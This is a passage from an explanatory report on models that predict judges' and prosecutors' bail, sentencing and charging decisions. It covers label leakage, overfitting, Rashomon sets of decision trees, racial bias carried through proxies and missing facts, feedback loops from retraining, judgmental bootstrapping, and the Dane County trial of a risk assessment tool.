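The label is the recorded decision, such as whether the magistrate granted a personal bond or how many months the judge imposed. Developers must keep the label out of the features, because otherwise the model is given the answer it is supposed to predict. Rodger and colleagues deleted the sentence lengths from the sentencing judgments, along with every mention of months and years. But a judge writes a sentencing judgment after deciding the sentence, and the text still contained phrases such as "band 4", which refers to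 a high starting point under New Zealand's guideline judgments. The model associated that phrase with longer sentences. A judge who wanted advice before sentencing would have no such text to enter, so the model would probably do worse in practice than in its test.

### Fitting and testing

For a yes-or-no decision, developers often fit the model by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

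Here N is the number of past cases. For case i, yᵢ is 1 if the judge detained the defendant and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the model's probability of detention. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what the judge did, and it grows steeply as that probability approaches zero. If the model's probability of detention is 80%, the loss is 0.22 if the judge detained the defendant and 1.61 if she released him. At 99%, the losses are 0.01 and 4.61. A computer adjusts the model's weights in small steps that lower the average loss, until the loss stops falling.

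This is why a decision model's output is roughly the average past decision. In the earlier example, judges detained 80 of 100 people with the same record. If the model gives all of them a 50% probability of detention, the average loss is 0.69. At 95% it is 0.64, and at 80% it reaches its minimum of 0.50. The calculation would be the same if half of the 80 detentions had been mistakes, because y records only what the judge did.

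Predicting the length of a sentence in months requires a different loss, and Rodger and colleagues used one based on the square of the error. Their model gives each phrase a weight and adds up the results. Some weights make sense. The word "sexual" lengthens the predicted sentence, while words from a statute on harmful digital communications, which has a two-year maximum, shorten it. But "taxi" lengthens the prediction and "spoon" shortens it, perhaps because those words happened to appear in a few unusual cases. Fitting a model to such coincidences is called overfitting, and it is the main reason for testing on new cases.

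Rodger and colleagues used 65% of the judgments to fit the model, 10% to decide when to stop fitting, and the remaining 25% to test it. The predictions were wrong by an average of 6 months on the judgments used for fitting and almost 12 months on the test judgments. The model accounted for 89% of the variation in sentences in the fitting set, but only 52% in the test set. An error of a year may be tolerable in a ten-year sentence, but it equals the maximum sentence for common assault in New Zealand.

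### Short rules for individual magistrates

Manchanda and colleagues tested whether a few simple rules could reproduce each magistrate's bail decisions. They used decision trees, in which a series of yes-or-no questions leads to a prediction. Each prediction in their trees takes at most five questions.

Consider an invented tree that uses some of the study's features. It first checks whether the defendant has ever had a bond revoked. If so, it predicts that the magistrate will refuse a personal bond. If not, it checks whether the charge is assault on a family member. For any other charge, it predicts a bond. For family assault, it predicts refusal if the defendant is 24 or under and a bond if the defendant is older. For example, the tree predicts a bond after two checks for a 30-year-old accused of trespass who has never had a bond revoked.

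The computer picks the questions and cut-offs that best reproduce the magistrate's past decisions. In the simplest version, each end point predicts whatever the magistrate did most often in the past cases that reached it. If 40 cases reached one end point and the magistrate refused a bond in 30 of them, the tree predicts refusal there and is wrong about the other 10.

A tree can predict well and still mislead someone who uses it as advice. The trees for one magistrate, Judge 17, suggest that the magistrate tended to grant personal bonds to people the immigration authorities had asked to have held. According to the hearing forms, magistrates usually expect those authorities to deal with them. A reader who saw only the prediction might conclude that the magistrate thought these defendants were safe to release.

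Different trees can also fit the same magistrate's decisions about equally well. For each magistrate, the researchers therefore collected all the trees that scored within 1% of the best one, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. The sets ranged from 7 trees to 1,188. In Judge 17's set, one tree used the defendant's age and another used a medical condition instead. Both fit the decisions well, so neither shows which of these facts the magistrate considered.

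The researchers first removed every case that all the trees in a magistrate's set got wrong. These made up about 18% of all cases, and between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's. The study's main result is that small trees captured at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Before the removal, the best tree's accuracy ranged from 61% to 99%, and it reached 85% for only four magistrates.

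Always predicting refusal would have been right in 82.5% of the cases overall. The best trees were less accurate than that for 13 of the 21 magistrates. This comparison is harsh, because the researchers fitted the trees to give grants and refusals equal importance, and always predicting refusal gets every grant wrong. Still, an accuracy of 80% means little when one decision is so common.

Removing cases that a tree predicted wrongly raises its accuracy even if the tree doesn't change. Judge 4's best tree was right in 66% of cases before the removal, and a new tree was right in 92% of the cases that remained. If the researchers had removed 28 of every 100 cases, all of them errors, the old tree would have been right in 66 of the remaining 72, which is also 92%.

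The researchers removed these cases because every one they checked by hand had wrong or incomplete data, which could have distorted the picture of how magistrates use the recorded facts. Removing them is sensible for describing a magistrate's usual habits, but it makes the 85% figure a poor guide to how well a tree would predict a new case, because nobody can tell that a case is unexplainable until the magistrate has decided it. The paper also reports no test of the final trees on held-out cases, so some of their accuracy may come from overfitting.

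### Similar cases, different magistrates

A model of one magistrate will predict another's decisions poorly if the two follow different rules. The decision trees for Judge 16 were wrong in about 6% of that magistrate's own cases, but much more often in those of Judges 1 and 8. Some magistrates were more alike. Judge 2's trees were wrong about a quarter of the time on both Judge 2's own cases and Judge 3's.

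To compare the decisions directly, the researchers picked a case and found two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a colleague. They measured similarity by the recorded facts, giving the most weight to important ones such as age and type of offence. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases got the same decision 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, and about 55% of the time when two magistrates did.

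Magistrates refuse a bond in 82.5% of cases, so two cases drawn at random from the whole pool will have the same outcome about 71% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues instead put random guessing at 50%, and describe the 55% as close to it. Compared with 71%, 76% is only a modest sign of consistency, and 55% is surprisingly low. The 55% may be so low because each pair of magistrates counted equally, so those with few cases and unusual refusal rates had a large effect on the average. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either figure alone, because both come from the same sets of cases.

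Part of the gap may reflect differences in the cases each magistrate heard. The researchers fitted another model to predict the magistrate from the facts of the case. It scored 12.7%, against 4.8% for chance, so the magistrates did not hear quite the same mix of cases.

The researchers also looked for the types of case in which magistrates differ most. One type involved defendants aged 24 or under who were accused of assaulting a family member and had no more than one earlier warrant. The trees for Judge 4 and Judge 7 gave opposite predictions in 305 of 326 such cases. The two magistrates did not decide the same cases, so this is a disagreement between the models. But if the models are right, tools fitted to each magistrate separately would usually give opposite advice in these cases, and a tool fitted to both would have to average their conflicting habits.

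### Following a case from hearing to hearing

The Harris County models predict a single decision. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, 2026) describes a model that follows a whole case and predicts what will happen at the next hearing. It was built from court records of 2,533 cases and 19,459 hearings in a mid-sized US city. For each hearing, the model gives separate probabilities for 20 outcomes, such as a bond, a guilty plea or a jail sentence, several of which can happen on the same day.

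The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. For each hearing, an existing language model called BERT turns the clerk's notes into 768 numbers. Rosen and Culotta add numbers for the charges, the defendant's earlier cases, race, gender and age, the bond, the date and the outcomes of the previous hearing. The transformer combines this information across only the hearings so far, giving more weight to the parts that help the prediction. They trained the model by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the 20 outcomes, the hearings and the cases.

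The court did not keep a structured record of what happened at each hearing, so the researchers wrote search patterns to find the 20 outcomes in the clerks' notes. They checked 100 entries, and every outcome the patterns found was correct. But when a clerk used an unexpected phrase, the patterns missed the event, and it counted as not having happened in both the fitting and the test.

Rosen and Culotta divided the cases into five parts and tested the transformer on each part after fitting it to the other four. They measured its predictions with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted outcomes that happened with the share of actual outcomes that were predicted. Pooled over all 20 outcomes (the "micro-F1"), the transformer scored 0.57, compared with 0.18 for random guesses based on each outcome's frequency. A simpler network, which goes through the hearings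 in order and keeps a running summary, scored 0.59. The difference between the two networks was no larger than the variation between the five parts, so the transformer was not clearly more accurate overall.

These scores rely on knowing how many outcomes each hearing had, which nobody would know in practice. If a hearing had three outcomes, the researchers took the model's three most probable outcomes as its predictions. When they instead counted every outcome above a set probability as a prediction, the transformer's score fell to between 0.52 and 0.53.

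The overall score also doesn't show how widely the model's scores varied between outcomes. The model scored 0.99 for whether a first appearance took place, 0.80 for the appointment of a public defender and 0.74 for the setting of a bond. It scored only 0.49 for charges refused, 0.34 for a sentence that included jail and 0.13 for charges accepted. In an average test part, it predicted about 12 of the 92 acceptances. A prosecutor might want advice on the charging decision, but she has little need for a prediction that a first appearance will take place.

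The clerks' notes contributed more than any other input the researchers tried removing. Removing the notes lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.53, whereas removing the defendant's race, gender and age made almost no difference. The notes probably contain details that the court's structured data lack. The researchers deliberately included extra cases with rare outcomes, so a 30% probability from this model does not mean that the outcome follows in 30% of such cases in the real court.

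### Decisions not to prosecute

General-purpose language models have trouble with charging decisions too. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave seven of them the facts of 4,630 Chinese cases, covering 190 charges, and asked what the prosecutors had decided. Legal experts removed phrases that gave away the answer, such as a statement that the evidence was sufficient. Nobody had fitted these models specifically to past charging decisions, so they are not decision models in the sense of this report.

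Chinese prosecutors can decline a case because the evidence is insufficient, because the suspect is not criminally liable or, at their discretion, because a minor offence needs no punishment. The table shows the F1 score for each decision.

| Prosecutors' decision | Average of seven models | Gemini 3.1 Pro (best overall) |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecute | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Decline: insufficient evidence | 0.59 | 0.83 |
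| Decline: no criminal liability | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Decline: discretion | 0.39 | 0.58 |

With the four decisions weighted equally, the models averaged 0.58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72. On average the models were right in 83% of cases, but mainly because most of the cases ended in prosecution. Chinese prosecutors publish far fewer of their decisions not to prosecute, so the mix of cases does not reflect their real caseload. The same models were better at naming the crime than at predicting whether prosecutors would pursue it, averaging 0.71 on a standard test in which they had to pick the right charge from more than 200.

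In one case that Gemini got wrong, a driver caused a fatal accident, turned himself in, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. The model identified his surrender and the grounds for leniency, but treated them only as reasons for a lighter sentence and predicted prosecution. The prosecutors decided that the same facts justified dropping the case.

Lu and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it whenever it matched the prosecutors' decision. In one version, discretionary decisions not to prosecute made up 55% of the training cases. The training mostly made the model predict that outcome more often. It identified 95% of such decisions in the benchmark, up from 16%, but only 14% of its predictions of that outcome were right, down from 37%.

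Lu and colleagues tested the seven models between February and April 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, which may well do better on the legal questions. Predicting how prosecutors use their discretion is a different problem, because the model also has to match how lenient a particular group tends to be.

### What the scores measure

All of these scores measure how closely predictions match what officials decided. Rodger and colleagues call a prediction "incorrect" when it differs from the real judgment, because nobody knows what the correct sentence would have been. They also think the error cannot come close to zero, because the judgments are inconsistent.

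A low score can therefore mean that the model is poor, that the data lack important facts, or that judges decide similar cases differently. In the example of 100 people with the same record, a model that uses only the record can be right about at most 80 of them, because it has to make the same prediction for everyone. That limit is the same whether the judges had good reasons for the 20 releases or chose them at random.

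A high score can come from consistently bad decisions. A magistrate who refused a bond to everyone, or to everyone from certain neighbourhoods, would be perfectly predictable. In the second case, an accurate model would reproduce the magistrate's bias.

When a prediction and a decision differ, the prediction may sometimes be closer to what should have happened. Rosen and Culotta describe a defendant charged with several domestic abuse offences, including a second offence. Their model gave a 99.5% probability that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim. The court made no such order, so the prediction counted as an error. According to the clerk's note, the court could not issue one because it had received no information about the victim.

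In other cases a lawyer can check both the model's prediction and the prosecutors' decision against the statute. One suspect in the Chinese benchmark was a village officer who had fabricated compensation records worth 47,550 yuan. Gemini treated him as a state official, for whom the threshold for a crime was 30,000 yuan, and predicted prosecution. The prosecutors held that the rule for state officials did not cover his work, so the threshold was 60,000 yuan and he had committed no crime. The decision about the driver in the fatal accident was discretionary, so no statute settles it. If the model had predicted that the prosecutors would drop that case, this would have shown only that its prediction matched their practice.

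## What does a model carry over from past decisions, and can it improve on them?

A decision model reproduces the regular patterns in past decisions, whether or not those patterns are just. It leaves out most of the variation that has no recorded reason. This can make it a better predictor than the officials who made those decisions, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of them share.

### Unequal treatment in the labels

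Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same charges and records. Judges detain 60 of the Black defendants and 40 of the white ones, and race is the only reason for the difference. A decision model that includes race gives the next Black defendant with that record a 60% probability of detention and the next white defendant 40%. Both predictions are accurate. If a developer adjusted the model to give everyone 40%, it would score worse on past cases. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) notes that failing to predict historical labels correctly can be part of the goal of making fair decisions.

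Risk scores have a similar problem. Their labels usually record arrests or convictions, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses convictions because arrest data can carry police bias, and accepts that convictions miss undetected crimes. The developer of a decision model can't switch to a less biased label in this way, because the past decisions are what the model predicts.

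### Why deleting race is not enough

One remedy is to delete race from the data. If nothing else in the files were related to race, the model would then give all 200 defendants the average, 50%. This would close the gap, partly by raising the figure for white defendants.

But other facts usually are related to race. Suppose 80 of the 100 Black defendants live in the north of the city and 80 of the 100 white defendants live in the south. The judges ignore addresses, but they still detain 56 of the 100 people from the north (48 Black and 8 white) and 44 of the 100 from the south. A model given addresses but not race will predict 56% for the north and 44% for the south. Its predictions will average 53.6% for Black defendants and 46.4% for white ones, so 7.2 points of the original 20-point gap remain. If the split in each half of the city were 95 to 5 instead of 80 to 20, 16.2 points would remain.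 White defendants in the north would also get a higher figure than before, because the judges detained their Black neighbours at a higher rate.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give postcode and age as real examples. In the US, risk scores leave out race but typically include age, and Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) tested a risk score that did not use race or ethnicity on New York bail cases. It still recommended release for white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

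Deleting a characteristic can also do harm. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores gender may overstate the risk for women. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two alternatives. Developers can process the inputs to remove their correlation with race, or they can add a fairness constraint when they fit the model. Either way, somebody has to decide which differences between groups are unwarranted, because that can't be determined from the records of past decisions.

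### Missing facts, earlier decisions and missing cases

A model can also pick up a racial pattern when officials had a good reason for each decision but nobody recorded it. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) give the example of witness statements that prosecutors read but researchers never receive. Suppose these statements make a charge more likely and are more common in cases against white suspects. A model without them will associate being white, or living in a mostly white area, with a higher chance of a charge. It will then overstate that chance for white suspects who have no witness against them. Missing facts are common in practice, and they account for many of the Harris County bail decisions that Manchanda and colleagues could not reproduce.

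The facts in a case file often result from earlier discretion. A prosecutor chose the charge, and a criminal record reflects earlier decisions by police, prosecutors and judges. If two men sell drugs equally often, but the police catch sellers twice as often in one man's neighbourhood, he may have four convictions when the other has two. A sentencing model would predict a longer sentence for him. The prediction would be accurate about how judges sentence people with four convictions, and the judges may have treated all of those people alike.

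Rehavi and Starr (2014), cited by Gaebler and colleagues, followed nearly 40,000 people through the US federal system from arrest to sentence. They found that a main cause of the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences was prosecutors' choice of charges with mandatory minimum terms. A sentencing model that takes the charge as an input would attribute that part of the gap to the charge. An auditor who compared Black and white defendants with the same charge might find no difference in the model's advice, because the unequal treatment happened before the charge reached the court.

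Which cases reach court also affects what a model predicts. Suppose a county has 100 shoplifting cases a year, and judges give one month in jail in the milder half and five months in the rest, an average of three. Prosecutors then start sending the milder half to a treatment programme instead of to court. The average sentence rises to five months, although no judge has become harsher. If a model is trained on these later sentences and its inputs do not separate mild cases from serious ones, it will predict five months for both. When a defendant with a mild case misses out on the programme, perhaps because it is full, the judge will see a prediction of five months.

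### How hard it is to measure unequal treatment

A developer would have to measure unequal treatment in the labels before correcting it. Gaebler and colleagues tried to measure it in charging decisions, using 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black arrestees and 50% of the white ones.

The researchers wanted to estimate what would happen if a prosecutor read the same file with a different race written on it. They adjusted for recorded facts such as the alleged offence, the person's criminal history, the place and time of the incident, and whether it involved a weapon. After these adjustments, prosecutors charged men 2.5 percentage points more often than similar women, and Black people 0.8 points less often than similar white people. The 95% confidence interval for the race difference ran from 1.8 points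 less often to 0.2 points more often.

The researchers' statistical model was in effect a decision model, and it predicted charging well. Given one charged case and one uncharged case, it would rank the charged one higher 86% of the time. But the data left out some of what the prosecutors knew, such as forensic evidence, so the researchers calculated how much a missing fact could change the estimated effect of race. A fact with as much explanatory power as the alleged offence could reverse the direction of the estimate, but one with as much as criminal history would not. In the most extreme case they considered, where the missing fact mattered as much as everything in the data except the alleged offences, the estimated effect could exceed 13 points.

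Equal charging rates can be a sign of discrimination. Suppose the police arrest Black people on weaker grounds, so that 40 of 100 Black arrestees have a strong police report against them, compared with 60 of 100 white arrestees. A prosecutor who charges 70% of strong cases and 30% of weak ones, regardless of race, will charge 46 of the Black arrestees and 54 of the white ones. If prosecutors instead charge 50 from each group, a researcher without the reports will see no difference, even though prosecutors have charged four more Black people and four fewer white people than the reports justify.

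Gaebler and colleagues ran a simulation on the same principle. When they left out the police reports, they underestimated the discrimination they had built into the charging decisions. Depending on the settings, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 1% to 30% of runs. When they included the reports, the estimates were accurate, even though the simulated arrests were discriminatory too.

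They conclude that race had a limited effect on charging in the real county. That seems the most reasonable reading, provided the missing evidence is not both important and unevenly distributed, but it applies only to the prosecutors. They charged 46% of 1,637 drug possession cases, with almost no difference by race. Yet 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents. Even if a model fitted to these decisions treated arrested people of every race alike, its advice would still reflect the police's choice of whom to arrest.

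### A lean towards prosecution

A check for racial bias can also miss a bias that affects everyone. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, expected to find racial bias when they asked the ChatGPT model GPT-3.5-Turbo to write over 140,000 legal memos, but instead found a consistent preference for prosecution. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a general language model that nobody had fitted to charging decisions, so it is neither a decision model nor a risk score in the sense used here. But companies already sell prosecutors drafting tools based on language models, and a draft memo can contain a recommendation.

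The researchers used 20 real police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, all about shoplifting or drugs. They made 30 copies of each, half describing the suspect as a Black man and half as a white man, with names to match. They also wrote a version of each report with a legal flaw. The flaws ranged from a small inconsistency to a serious constitutional violation by the police. The model wrote as the assistant of either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, with either short or detailed instructions. It wrote 30 memos for each combination and gave each case a score. On the detailed scale, a score above 50 out of 100 favoured charges.

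The suspect's race changed the average score by less than half a point. The average for an unaltered report was about 74 with detailed instructions from a defence lawyer and about 80 with a prosecutor's instructions. With the defence lawyer's instructions, a minor flaw lowered the average by about 4 points and a moderate one by about 6, so the scores still favoured charges. Only a severe flaw lowered the score substantially, by about 35 points. One memo noted that the substance in a drug case had not tested positive for cocaine, but still predicted that the prosecution would go ahead.

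Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Pulvino and colleagues did not compare the scores with what real prosecutors did in the same cases, and a prosecutor might reasonably charge many of the suspects in the unaltered reports. The defence lawyer's instructions were to say what the prosecutor was likely to do, so predicting a charge there does not by itself show a bias towards the prosecution. The short and detailed instructions used different scales, so their results are hard to compare. The small effect of moderate flaws is better evidence, because the researchers knew that those reports had got worse and could see how little the scores changed.

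They suggest that the lean comes from the model's training text. Charging documents and police press releases are written from the prosecution's side, and cases that prosecutors drop leave fewer documents. Bias from missing cases is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test it. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also several generations old. In the Chinese benchmark described earlier, the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly good at recognising cases that prosecutors had dropped for lack of evidence.

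A tool that was equally biased towards charging everyone would still affect groups unequally. If the police arrest a disproportionate number of Black people, raising every arrested person's chance of being charged by the same amount adds a disproportionate number of charges against Black people.

### When advice becomes data

Once judges use a decision model, it influences their later sentences. If developers then retrain the model on those sentences, they create a feedback loop. A simple calculation illustrates the possible effect, although real judges will not behave exactly as it assumes.

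Suppose judges have been giving 24 months for a certain offence, so the model predicts 24. The judges now decide that 18 months is right. They give the model's figure and their own view equal weight, so in the first year they impose 21 months. Developers retrain the model each year on the previous year's sentences, so in the second year it predicts 21 and the judges impose 19.5. In the third year they impose 18.75 months, which is still more than they think is right.

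The delay is longer if the model learns from older cases. The table compares three ways of maintaining the same model, assuming that every sentence before the change was 24 months.

| Year | Retrained on last year's sentences | Retrained on the last five years' sentences | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 months | 21 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 21 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 20.4 | 21 |

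Sentences also fall toward 18 months more slowly when judges give the model more weight. If w is that weight and developers retrain the model each year on the previous year's sentences, the sentence in year t is 18 + 6wᵗ months. With a weight of 80%, it is still about 21 months in the third year.

So far we have assumed that the judges' own view stays at 18 months, but judges also learn what is normal from what courts do. Suppose that each year their view moves halfway towards the sentences they have just imposed. With yearly retraining, sentences will then settle at 20 months rather than 18. Later judges would sincerely think 20 was right, and nothing in the records would show that judges had once wanted shorter sentences.

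The model slows a change in the judges' views by the same amount whether the change is well founded or comes from a brief panic over one notorious crime. Many people would be glad of the delay in the case of a panic.

The loop also makes judges look more united than they are. Suppose one judge thinks an offence deserves 12 months and another thinks it deserves 24. If both give half their weight to a model that recommends 18, they impose 15 and 21. The gap between their sentences falls from 12 months to 6, although they disagree as much as before. A tool that displays the range of past sentences will then show a narrower range, which a new judge may take as evidence of a strong consensus. If this persuades the judges to give the model three quarters of the weight, the gap shrinks to 3 months. To measure how much its judges disagree, a court would need a record of the sentence each would have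 imposed without the model.

### The case for a model of the judge

Psychologists have long argued for such models on the grounds that a formula fitted to a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their answers to a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula to predict that psychologist's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. The formulas were still generally better at diagnosis than the psychologists whose judgements they were fitted to.

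Dawes (1972) calls these "bootstrapping models" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, and psychologists now call the method judgemental bootstrapping. A psychologist may have a good general idea of which answers matter but apply it inconsistently, because she is tired or has just seen a very different patient. The formula applies the same idea the same way every time, which is why it seems to produce knowledge from nowhere.

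The condition for success can be written as an equation. Let m be the correlation between the formula's output and the true outcome, and let R be the correlation between the formula's output and the person's judgements. The part of the judgements that the formula does not capture is the residual, and c is the residual's correlation with the true outcome. Then

accuracy of the person = R·m + √(1 − R²)·c

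where accuracy means the correlation between the person's judgements and the outcome. Suppose m is 0.5 and R is 0.8. If the residual is pure noise, c is zero and the person's accuracy is 0.4, so the formula wins. If the residual contains useful information and c is 0.3, the person's accuracy is 0.58 and the person wins. With these values of m and R, the two are equal when c is about 0.17.

The residual in a judge's decisions contains both U, the informative facts that nobody recorded, and ε, the noise. Bootstrapping improves on the judge when ε matters more than U, which depends on the kind of decision and the data the court keeps.

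Dawes also argued that linear models with randomly chosen weights predict better than people do, provided that each weight has the right sign. In a bail model, for example, more missed court dates would have to raise the predicted risk. If random weights are enough, a bootstrapping model's success does not show that it has captured anything subtle about the expert's thinking.

### Bail decisions in New York

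In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested a risk score and then a decision model on real judges' decisions. They used the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges there to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers had a clear outcome to measure. They built the risk score from a series of small decision trees, each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain.

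The judges' decisions often did not match the predicted risk. The judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants with the highest risk scores, and 56% of these released defendants missed court.

To show that the score could do better, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, the problem that outcomes are known only for defendants who were released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that which outcomes are missing depends on who pays bail as well as on the judge. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, every method of doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

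Differences between judges partly solve this problem. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a court, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 10 with the highest risk scores. If 6 of those 10 missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did. That is three fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people released, and the comparison uses only the known outcomes of released defendants.

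This comparison can test only whether the score is better at choosing whom else to jail. Testing whether it could safely release people whom the judges had jailed requires outcomes that were never observed, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated them in their main simulation from similar defendants who went free. In that simulation, letting the score choose whom to release could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances. The researchers still found gains when they varied their assumptions about the jailed defendants. They also found that a release rule could reduce crime and racial disparities at the same time.

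The most important result for decision models came from a second model, which the researchers trained to predict whether the judge would release each defendant. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of these predictions, starting with those whom judges were most likely to release. This "predicted judge" did better than the real judges and achieved a good part of the risk score's gain. Although the judges had seen the defendants in person and the model had not, their departures from their usual practice seem on balance to have made their decisions worse. In the equation above, c was too low for the judges to outperform the model.

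This result is strong evidence for bootstrapping because it comes from professionals doing their real work. But it is from a simulation in which the model replaced the judges instead of advising them, and a judge who saw the prediction might follow it in the wrong cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what judges add or lose when they override a risk score's recommendations.

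### Shared mistakes and missing outcomes

The predicted judge did worse than the risk score because it had learned the judges' common mistakes. If most judges underestimate the danger posed by certain kinds of defendants, a model of their decisions will recommend releasing them every time. The risk score can correct such a mistake because its developers fitted it to what defendants did.

Averaging past decisions reduces noise but does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Suppose sentences for similar cases vary with a standard deviation of 6 months. If a model averages 36 such cases, the noise in its prediction falls to about 1 month. But if every judge adds 3 months for defendants from a certain neighbourhood, the average of their sentences includes the full 3 months, whether the model uses 36 cases or 36,000. More data only makes the biased figure more precise. If only one judge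 has such a habit, a model fitted to the whole court will dilute it, while one fitted to that judge will preserve it.

Systematic mistakes seem to be common. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, a later study of New York bail decisions by Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make consistent errors about the risk of misconduct, given the defendant's characteristics. A model fitted to one of those judges' decisions would learn the errors as if they were the judge's policy.

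All of these findings depend on an outcome that people accept as a test. Goldberg used the patients' diagnoses, and Kleinberg and colleagues used missed court dates. Without such an outcome, nobody can calculate m or c, so nobody can tell whether a judge's departures from her usual practice are insight or noise. For a charging model, convictions could be a partial test of whether the evidence was sufficient, but only in cases that prosecutors pursued, and they would not show whether the prosecution was in the public interest.

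Sentences are harder still to evaluate, because reoffending shows only whether a sentence prevented crime. A judge who shortens a term because the offender showed remorse may be right about what the offender deserves, even if the offender later commits another crime. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* addresses ethical objections to using formulas in social decisions, and discusses using equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police. The weights in such a choice express how much each consideration ought to count, and no later event can show that they were correct.

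A sentencing model can still make sentences more consistent, and a court can value that without agreeing on the ideal sentence. The New York result supports no more than this for sentencing, because it shows that consistency improved bail decisions, which researchers could check against what defendants did.

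## Does advice change bail decisions?

Advice changes some bail decisions. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, advice moved about six in 100 decisions into line with the recommendation, but overall use of cash bail barely changed. In Kentucky, judges became markedly more lenient when the state added a recommendation to a score they already knew.

Both places used risk scores with recommendations, so neither tested a decision model. Some of the findings probably still apply. An explicit suggestion can influence an experienced official who already has the facts of the case, and a court could turn a decision model's output into the same kind of suggestion. But these studies don't show how much weight a judge would give to what her colleagues usually do. A decision model's suggestions would also tend to match judges' own choices more often from the start, because developers fit the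 model to judges' past decisions, so there would be fewer decisions to change.

### The Dane County trial

The tool in Dane County was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures completed in 2013. By 2020 dozens of American jurisdictions, including three entire states, had adopted it, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). The PSA gives points for nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal record, and does not use race or sex. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.

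Scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction can write its own rules for turning them into a recommendation, so two counties could recommend different things for the same person. In Dane County, the choice was between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail.

A court commissioner (the "judge" in the published analyses) made that choice in a hearing that usually lasted three to seven minutes. The commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender. Wisconsin law limits bail to the amount needed to make the person return to court, and in practice commissioners concentrated on the risk that the person would not return. This gave them some reason to discount a recommendation that rested mainly on the risk of new crime.

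Court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible case but provided the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so prosecutors could not choose which cases got a printout. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The county had introduced the tool about a month before the trial began, so commissioners may have remembered its patterns even in cases without the printout. The trial's estimate of the tool's effect would then be too small.

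The printout contained the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Prosecutors told Greiner and colleagues that their own record searches were sometimes less thorough than those done for the PSA. Both lawyers could also see the printout, and commissioners ordinarily ordered a signature bond if the prosecutor agreed to one. The trial therefore measured the effect of the whole printout. Some of that effect may have come from a more complete criminal history or from how the printout changed the lawyers' arguments.

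The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months, 948 with the printout and 943 without. The percentages below come from the counts in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020).

| | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Smaller cash bail (up to $1,000) | 13.7% | 14.0% |
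| Larger cash bail | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Missed court | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| New crime | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| New violent crime | 6.3% | 5.2% |

Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on bail decisions or defendants' behaviour. Ben-Michael and colleagues later used a slightly updated version of the data, in which 18% of people missed court, fewer than in the earlier version.

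Agreement with the recommendation did rise, by the 5.6 percentage points mentioned earlier. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in the trial's own counts, 70% is how often commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation when they had not seen it.

### Judge alone, tool alone, and judge with the tool

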